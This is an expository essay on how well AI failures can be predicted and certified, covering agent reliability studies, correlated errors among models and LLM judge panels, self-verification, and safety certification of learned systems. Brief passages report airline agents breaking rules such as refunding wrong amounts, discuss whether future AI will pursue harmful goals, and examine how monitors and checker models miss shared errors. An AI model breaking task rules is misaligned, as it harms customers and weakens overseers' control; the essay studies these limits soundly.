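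Probes require access to a model's internal activity, which customers of closed services usually do not have. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that tests of a model's outputs can miss a fault completely. Suppose two models are identical except that one gives a large weight to an input that is zero in every test case. Both models will have the same accuracy, calibration and confidence in testing. If that input changes to 1 in use, the second model can start to fail. No calculation based only on test inputs, outputs and right answers can tell the two models apart, so an assessor trained on test results cannot either.

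The theorem proves that such pairs of models can exist, but not that they are common. Access to the weights helps only if an inspector recognises the extra weight as a problem, which is much harder in a model with billions of weights.

### Matching profiles to workplace tasks

Companies often need to decide which jobs to give an AI system before they have test questions for those jobs. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) adapt the general-scales method to this problem. They estimated the abilities of six Google and OpenAI models from 19,535 test questions. They also surveyed 410 employees, who chose the five most important activities in their work and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five capabilities it most needed.

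The six models had similar strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, practical reasoning and keeping track of objects. Employees gave planning a lot of weight in almost every activity, so the models' weakness in planning matters for many kinds of work.

A model's suitability score for an activity is a weighted geometric mean of its capability levels. If two capabilities are equally important and a model's levels are 16 and 1, its score is √(16 × 1) = 4. A model with a level of 4 in both gets the same score. But if the work requires a level of at least 2 in each, only the second model can succeed. The score is a way to compare models and tasks, not a test of whether a model meets a minimum requirement, and Prunty and colleagues say it is not a calibrated probability of success.

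They checked the method on 20 simulated agents whose abilities they had set. The estimates of each agent's relative strengths correlated at 0.92 with the true values. However, the simulation used the same assumptions as the analysis, so it cannot show whether those assumptions hold for real work. For now, the method offers rough location predictability. It can suggest which tasks a company should try first, but not how often a model will fail at them.

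### Fifteen agents over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues asked whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web research and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They left out another 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys, which make an agent look overconfident when it confidently gives the right answer.

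Each agent attempted every task five times with the same instructions, and the researchers also wrote five rewordings of each task. In separate tests, they made tools fail 20% of the time and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded.

The study calculates twelve measures from these results. One is the consistency score, the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of successful runs on a task. With five runs, each task contributes one of three values:

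| Successes in five runs | (2*p* − 1)² |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five on every task therefore scores only 0.04. Even an overseer who knew those success rates exactly could not use them to predict which runs will fail.

Five runs give only a rough estimate. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average, because luck makes some tasks look consistent.

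Consistency was low for all the models, and newer ones did not reliably improve on both tests. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but take them in a different order. They handled failed tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. A newer agent's confidence is therefore a more reliable guide to how many tasks will fail, but not always to which ones. The agents rated their confidence only after finishing a task, so a low rating could prompt someone to review a refund but could not stop the agent from paying it.

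The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness (how well performance holds up under changes) and the quality of the confidence ratings. Over the 24 months it rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The score leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare but severe harm. On the airline tasks, the newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

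These results come from only two tests, and each used a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. According to Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for AI agents, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on another test, CORE-Bench, with a new scaffold, especially after the researchers corrected some grading errors. That result concerns accuracy, but a different scaffold could change an agent's consistency too.

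The temperature settings are another limitation. Temperature controls how much random choice a model uses. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. They could not do this for the reasoning models, which ran on their default settings. Since many of the newer models are reasoning models, the comparison between older and newer models may understate how much consistency has improved.

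Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, also covers 15 agents and reports only small gains in reliability. The study's results therefore don't show whether the stronger models released later in 2026 are more consistent.

### Systematic and random errors

An agent may fail because it makes the same mistake every time or because its results vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula:

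error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. One model answers 12 half the time and 14 half the time. Its average is 13, so its bias² is 9, its variance is 1 and its mean squared error is 10. Another model answers 7 or 13 equally often. Its average is 10, so its bias is 0 and its error of 9 is all variance. Averaging many answers would correct the second model but leave the first at 13.

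The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family answer questions on science, general knowledge, programming and safety, repeating most questions at least 30 times. They calculated the random share of the error, which is the variance divided by the total error. This share was higher on questions that took the models longer to reason through. It was also higher among the longer attempts at the same question, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

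Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, the share of errors that were random fell as the models got larger. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy.

Random and systematic errors call for different methods of prediction. Nobody can tell from a question alone which attempt will contain a random error, but repeating the question can reveal that the answers disagree. Combining the answers can also reduce random error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from several o4-mini answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias did not change. A model with a systematic error will give much the same wrong answer each time, so repetition can be falsely reassuring. However, an assessor or experienced user can learn to expect such an error because it recurs on the same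 cases.

Agents often cannot use repetition in this way, because they cannot undo a payment or a file deletion and try again. If long tasks do produce a larger share of random errors, overseers may be able to estimate how often an agent will fail on them but have more trouble predicting which attempts will fail.

The online post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the study's experiments do not establish its conclusion. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting questions by the length of the reasoning also sorts them by difficulty. Comparing attempts at the same question removes that problem, but it does not show that long reasoning causes random errors, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused. An overseer could still treat unusually long reasoning as a warning, but the warning would come only after the model had done much of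 the work.

Another post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the random share doesn't measure the size of the error. Almost all of a model's error could be random even if the total were tiny. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that a model with such small errors would be in a much better position. Their argument is mainly about whether future AI systems will consistently pursue harmful goals. The objection also means that an overseer who wants to predict failures needs to know the total error as well as the random share.

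### Would greater capability make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, and that nobody would need to predict its failures. But they say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep creating harder tests as agents improve.

Under their formula, an agent's consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)², where *a* is its average success rate.

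| Average success rate | Lowest possible consistency |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

An agent that becomes accurate enough must therefore also become consistent, but its discrimination need not improve. An agent that succeeds on 99% of 10,000 tasks still fails on 100, and its confidence may not indicate which ones. An assessor might find a pattern, but it would have only about 10 failures to learn from in every 1,000 labelled cases, and those failures might have several causes.

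## Do backups and copies fail together?

Engineers often protect a system with redundancy, such as a second sensor or three computers that vote. A backup helps only if it works when the main part fails. Ariane 5's backup unit failed too, because it ran the same code as the active unit and measured the same movements.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose each of two channels fails in 1% of uses. If the failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one channel doesn't make a failure in the other more likely, both fail in 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of uses. If half of each channel's failures have a cause that stops both, the channels fail together in about 0.5% of uses, fifty times as often.

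| Share of each channel's failures that also stop the other | Times both fail in a million uses |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 10% | about 1,080 |
| 50% | about 5,000 |
| All | 10,000 |

Even a small shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit of a backup. A third channel with the same weakness would add little, because the shared cause would stop all three.

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults occur independently in redundant parts if the parts have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and good shielding. Software doesn't wear out, but a design fault is there from the start and in every copy.

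Some engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three programs each fail on one input in a million and run once a second. If they fail independently, the vote goes wrong in about one hour in 100 million. If their failures aren't independent, the chance of a wrong vote in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

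### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random cases. A heavily tested reference program supplied the right answers.

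The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

Some programmers made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, but it must accept both 0 and 180 degrees, and these programmers left out one of the two. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Each common fault the researchers analysed affected programs from both universities, so teaching at one university can't explain the overlap.

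Voting still helped. A single program failed on 700 cases in a million on average, and a group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on about one case in a million.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested real N-version programming. They argued that the researchers had imposed no development standards on the student programmers, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

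In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had lower failure rates than any their critics had published. The 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment, and the students had already done their own testing. The critics' specification was longer partly because it prescribed algorithms, which left less room for diversity. The critics also had not tested statistically for independence. They had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input.

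A critic argued that a vote among programs gives a wrong result only if most of them make similar errors, since different wrong outputs leave no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no output has still failed. That is true of a flight control system that must keep working. But a railway signal can turn red when its two programs disagree, so an error goes undetected only if both programs make the same one.

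The reply is convincing on program quality, but the programs averaged only 554 lines. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied and did not claim that N-version programming was useless. One of the critics took part in a later NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs and, according to the reply, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

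### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake, which many programs made, was calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

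Having programs vote in groups of three cut the average failure rate from 387 to 131 per million cases. One very poor program accounted for more than half of the original rate, so much of the gain came from outvoting it.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, in which 12 models solved 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

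### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Those experiments tested programs that models had written. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

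Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. Pairs of more accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for shared company and design.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option may be much more plausible than the others, and if the answer key has an error, good models will all give the same right answer and be marked wrong.

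Agreement between models also rises with accuracy simply because both are right more often. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and still found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

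Voting among models corrects fewer errors when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option in 87% of cases on average.

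### Panels of judges

Developers often ask several models to judge an answer and treat agreement as evidence that the verdict is right. How much evidence it provides depends on the average correlation between the judges' errors, *r*. This is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges err on exactly the same cases. A standard formula converts *k* judges into a number of independent ones:

effective number of judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

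In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Their panels included a group of three leading models: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

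| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five smaller open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models from different developers (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five smaller models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

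When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.39 any number of them is equivalent to at most 2.6 independent judges. Kohli estimated that panels of people were equivalent to about four to six independent judges, but the answers counted as correct were themselves human majority opinions.

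A panel's accuracy depends on more than the independence of its judges. The judges in the mixed panel of 11 were the most independent, but their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%.

Some evidence also points to more varied errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that three leading models had only 16–21% of their errors in common when they checked research and programming work by AI agents. This overlap may still be more than chance, since two models that each erred independently on 10% of cases would share about 5% of their combined errors.

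### Models that check other models

A model can be especially bad at checking its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to questions about medical images without naming the model that wrote them. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had written the answer itself. A model that accepted 20% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 37% to 68% of its own.

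In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues compared 37 models and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

However, using a different model does not guarantee a good check. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), one company's model checked the answers that another company's model gave to school mathematics problems. The checker's verdicts implied an error rate of about 3%, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The paper attributes the missed errors partly to weaknesses the two models share and partly to mistakes too subtle for the checker.

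Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in programs and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote this material found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by a leading model from another company found 57%. But two reviews by the second model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the second model's greater ability could explain the improvement.

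### Why do the errors match?

Developers train language models on overlapping collections of text, with similar methods, so their models may learn the same false statements and shortcuts. The evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not rule out others. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a model with different random seeds, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Yet among Kohli's judges, pairs from the same company were only slightly more alike than other pairs, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding a model from a second company therefore does not guarantee an independent judgment.

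Difficulty could also explain some shared errors, as it could for the 1986 programmers, who named similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Hossain and colleagues used the smaller models' results to adjust for difficulty, but the correlation between leading models barely changed. This adjustment would not account for questions that are hard only for leading models.

The clearest source of correlation is one model copied into many products. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. If every employer used the same model and got the same ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. The figure was about 20% with randomly chosen models, and would be 0.3% with random rankings. Some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so these shared rejections may not all have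 been mistakes.

### What changes for an overseer

Correlation can make a single event much larger without changing the average failure rate. Suppose 1,000 copies of a system each fail on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, about one fails each day, and more than five fail on fewer than one day in 1,000. If a shared condition triggers every failure, all 1,000 fail together on one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. A robotaxi company with only enough staff for the average day would be overwhelmed on the day they all failed.

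Even long tests can miss this risk. In another example from Butler and Finelli, two programs each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure.

Second opinions are still useful when they disagree. Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% when any judge disagreed, so an overseer could check the disputed cases first. The unanimous cases would still need some random checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends testing a checker on the errors its partner model makes, because a checker that is excellent at finding other errors may miss those. A different kind of check, such as running a program or measuring a radiation dose, is less likely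 to make the same mistakes as a language model.

Identical copies have an advantage after a failure. If one vehicle would meet a dangerous situation once in 20 years, a fleet of 1,000 would meet it about once a week, so developers can learn of the problem much sooner. One update can then repair every copy. Separately written programs with the same mistake need separate repairs, though diagnosing one shows engineers what to look for in the others. With a learned model, developers may know which cases fail without knowing why, and an update that corrects those cases can introduce new errors into every copy.

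## What can testing and certification establish for each kind of system?

A regulator has to judge how often a flight control system will fail in service before approving it. The usual target for failures that could destroy an aircraft is no more than one in a billion flight hours. No test of practical length can show that software meets this target, whether people wrote it or it learned from data.

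### A billion hours of testing

If a program fails once in a billion hours on average, a tester running one copy would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, the average wait is about 114,000 years with ten copies on test and 114 years with 10,000.

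The tester could instead run the program for a long time without a failure and conclude that failures must be rare. To find out how rare, let *p* be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

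(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 500 patients that the Tyler clinic treated before its first Therac-25 accident, the rule gives the 0.6% limit mentioned earlier. It also shows how long a clean record must be to support a given claim.

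| Claim | Record needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| At most one failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| At most one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (about 342,000 years) |

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States, where the rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

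Testing can support more modest claims. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives a target of one failure in 1,000 demands for the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Testers can simulate 3,000 demands. Flight control software has a much stricter target and processes new inputs at least ten times a second, so testers cannot use simulation to speed up the work in the same way.

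Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure rate fell steeply as its developers removed the first six bugs, and assumed the trend would continue. The developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood describes a similar slowdown in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

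The last fix might also have introduced a new bug. For safety-critical software, Littlewood therefore recommends treating a program as new after each fix and counting only the failure-free time since the latest fix.

Butler and Finelli conclude that society must either accept a much lower reliability target or give up trying to demonstrate the target by experiment, and they find neither option appealing.

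### What aviation relies on instead

Aviation regulators kept the target for the aircraft's systems but did not require software developers to measure a failure rate. They rely mainly on evidence about how developers wrote and checked the software. The main standard for this is DO-178C, which has five levels based on how much harm a failure could do.

At the most demanding level, developers divide each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code directly from them. They record which requirement each piece of code serves, and reviewers check every step. Testers then derive tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code those tests run. If the tests never run some piece of code, a requirement or a test may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

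Suppose a requirement states that an autopilot must disconnect if it loses the glideslope signal below 1,500 feet. The code has one decision with two conditions. At the highest level, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests:

| Below 1,500 feet? | Signal lost? | Autopilot disconnects? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |

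The first and second tests differ only in the signal, and the first and third differ only in altitude. If the programmer had left out the altitude condition, the third test would fail.

This process gives good evidence that the code does what its requirements state, but it does not produce a failure rate or show that the requirements are right. Perfect traceability would not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure, because the specification for the rocket's reference units left out its trajectory.

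### Where the process breaks down for a neural network

In Pai's aircraft example, a network looks for "No Entry" signs. Developers can't divide the requirement "detect the sign" into detailed requirements about pixels, so the data have to serve as the specification. The National Academies point out that the data can never cover every possible input.

Developers also cannot trace the requirement to particular weights. One weight may affect the network's response to signs, shadows and painted lines, and the response to a sign depends on thousands or millions of weights. Tracing the requirement to the written code doesn't help, because the code would be the same if the network had learned to detect a different object.

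Structural coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network but almost meaningless, because processing a single photograph can run nearly every line of the code, including both branches of the rule that sets negative values to zero. Testers could instead try to cover combinations of active and inactive units, but a network with only 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number.

Review fails for a similar reason. A reviewer can notice that the autopilot's code lacks an altitude condition, but cannot tell from a network's weights that it will miss signs at dusk. Mathematicians can prove that some networks will give the same answer after certain small changes to an image. The National Academies report that the proof methods cover only narrow kinds of change and do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing, which cannot demonstrate a rate of one in a billion.

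Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) also describe some aspects of machine learning as fundamentally incompatible with traditional design assurance. The problem is smaller when a failure would do little harm, because DO-178C does not require structural coverage at its lower levels.

### The replacements so far

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. As the National Academies explain, a system may work as its makers intended but meet a situation beyond its abilities, or a driver may misuse it in a foreseeable way. Developers who follow the standard look for such situations, reduce the risk from those they know about, and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

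ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. To follow it, developers must derive safety requirements for the AI component, check the quality and completeness of its data, and argue, with evidence, that the component is safe enough. As with ISO standards generally, compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

In aviation, EASA (2026) accepts that developers may be unable to fully describe a learned system's behaviour by passing requirements down from the system to its parts. It asks for evidence that the system works within a declared operational domain, including robustness tests and checks that the training data represent that domain. It also asks how the operator will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment. Any human "in the loop" must have a realistic role in supervising the system.

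EASA published guidance on systems that assist or cooperate with people in March 2024. In June 2026 it proposed an expanded version that adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and more advanced automation. It proposed its first regulations on AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

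SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write an industry standard. The committee first listed the reasons existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI, according to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* compared other standards and guidelines with the committee's draft objectives for learned systems and found that only three covered more than half of those objectives.

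The new standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December. According to The Air Current, the first version will cover only models that learned from labelled examples and stop changing after training. It would exclude self-updating models and controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

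The National Academies' 2025 report is a research agenda and has no legal force. It compares the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier with the 99.9999999% that safety engineers commonly expect of a critical system, and concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot reach that level.

The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because misclassifying one image doesn't necessarily cause an accident. At ten images a second, a 3% error rate means 1,080 misclassified images an hour. If a system looked at each sign six times and its errors were independent, it would get all six wrong for fewer than one sign in a billion. In practice, six photographs of the same half-hidden sign are likely to cause the same mistake.

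The report therefore recommends building safety into the whole system, for example by adding radar or a component that detects faults. Suppose a learned controller gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and a simple written monitor fails to block one dangerous command in 100,000. Together they would let a dangerous command through once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers could support the first figure with 30,000 hours without a dangerous command. They could support the second with a test in which the monitor blocked all of 300,000 simulated dangerous commands, if these resembled the commands the controller would really give.

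A monitor works when a short rule can recognise danger, such as a command to bank an aircraft too steeply. Monitoring is much harder when the danger is a pedestrian the main system has missed, because the monitor would have to detect the pedestrian itself. The National Academies describe the same difficulty for a component that checks whether a car is still in the conditions it was designed for. If that component uses machine learning to recognise fog, it will also make mistakes.

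### Evidence from process and evidence from use

One view is that learned systems cannot meet the old standard of evidence and should stay out of the most critical roles until they can. New Lines Institute (2026) lists three sources of unreliability in language models: benchmark improvements come without guarantees, scores are unstable, and results are hard to transfer to real use. The National Academies similarly want manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it enters broad use, instead of leaving investigators to study its safety after accidents.

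Supporters of the opposite view can argue that the old evidence was weaker than it looked, because it showed that developers had followed a careful process, but nobody could test whether the result met the billion-hour target. Certified software still left A320 flight-control computers vulnerable to solar flares, according to Airbus. A large fleet's record, by contrast, includes failures caused by wrong requirements and conditions nobody thought to specify.

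The case for trusting process evidence also rests partly on statistics from use. The National Academies cite a fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before having a fatal accident. This record reflects good pilots, engines and maintenance as well as good software, but it is still a reason to trust the methods behind the whole system. Learned systems don't yet have a comparable record in flight control.

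A fleet's record is more useful for measuring common failures than rare ones. Waymo's first 100 million driverless miles were enough to measure the rate of minor crashes quite precisely. But even if no one had died during those miles, the record would be compatible with a rate of up to three deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. For an aircraft, where one failure could kill hundreds of people, waiting for the record to accumulate would be unacceptable.

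Evidence from use also comes only after the public has taken the risk, so it is better suited to gradual expansion than to a first approval. A company could start with low speeds and a few vehicles, then expand as the record supports stronger claims. It would have to record both mileage and incidents because, as Pan and colleagues point out, incident counts alone don't give a failure rate. For a narrow controller with short, readable code, process evidence is still better at the start, because engineers can check how the controller behaves at each limit before anyone depends on it.

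### Future use must resemble past use

Both kinds of evidence depend on the system's future use resembling what developers tested or planned for. Littlewood points out that test results predict reliability only if the test cases represent real operation, and that engineers cannot calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its measured reliability in another.

Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars travels 300 million miles without a fatal crash, 99% of them on clear roads and 1% in snow.

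| Driving conditions | Miles without a fatal crash | Highest rate compatible with the record, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 300 million | 1 |
| Clear roads | 297 million | about 1 |
| Snow | 3 million | 100 |

If the company expands to a city where half the driving is in snow, the record is compatible with a rate there of up to 50 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The cars might be just as safe in the new city, but the company can't tell from the record. It at least knows to treat snow separately. It wouldn't know to do that for a difference nobody recorded, like the chest drains that the collapsed-lung detector wrongly relied on.

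Software updates also weaken the evidence. If a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and gets new software every month, each version covers about 8 million miles. On Littlewood's cautious rule, even a month without a fatality would not rule out a fatality rate more than 30 times the human one. This rule is probably too strict for a small change to written code, because engineers can often show which functions the change could affect. Retraining a network can alter all its weights, so engineers have less reason to assume that the rest of its behaviour stayed the same.

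Process evidence also loses its value when a system's use changes, as it did when Ariane 4's software flew on Ariane 5. A single comparison with the new rocket's trajectory would have exposed the software's false assumption. But a learned system has no complete list of its assumptions, so its overseers usually have to collect and label new data to find out whether the old evidence still applies.
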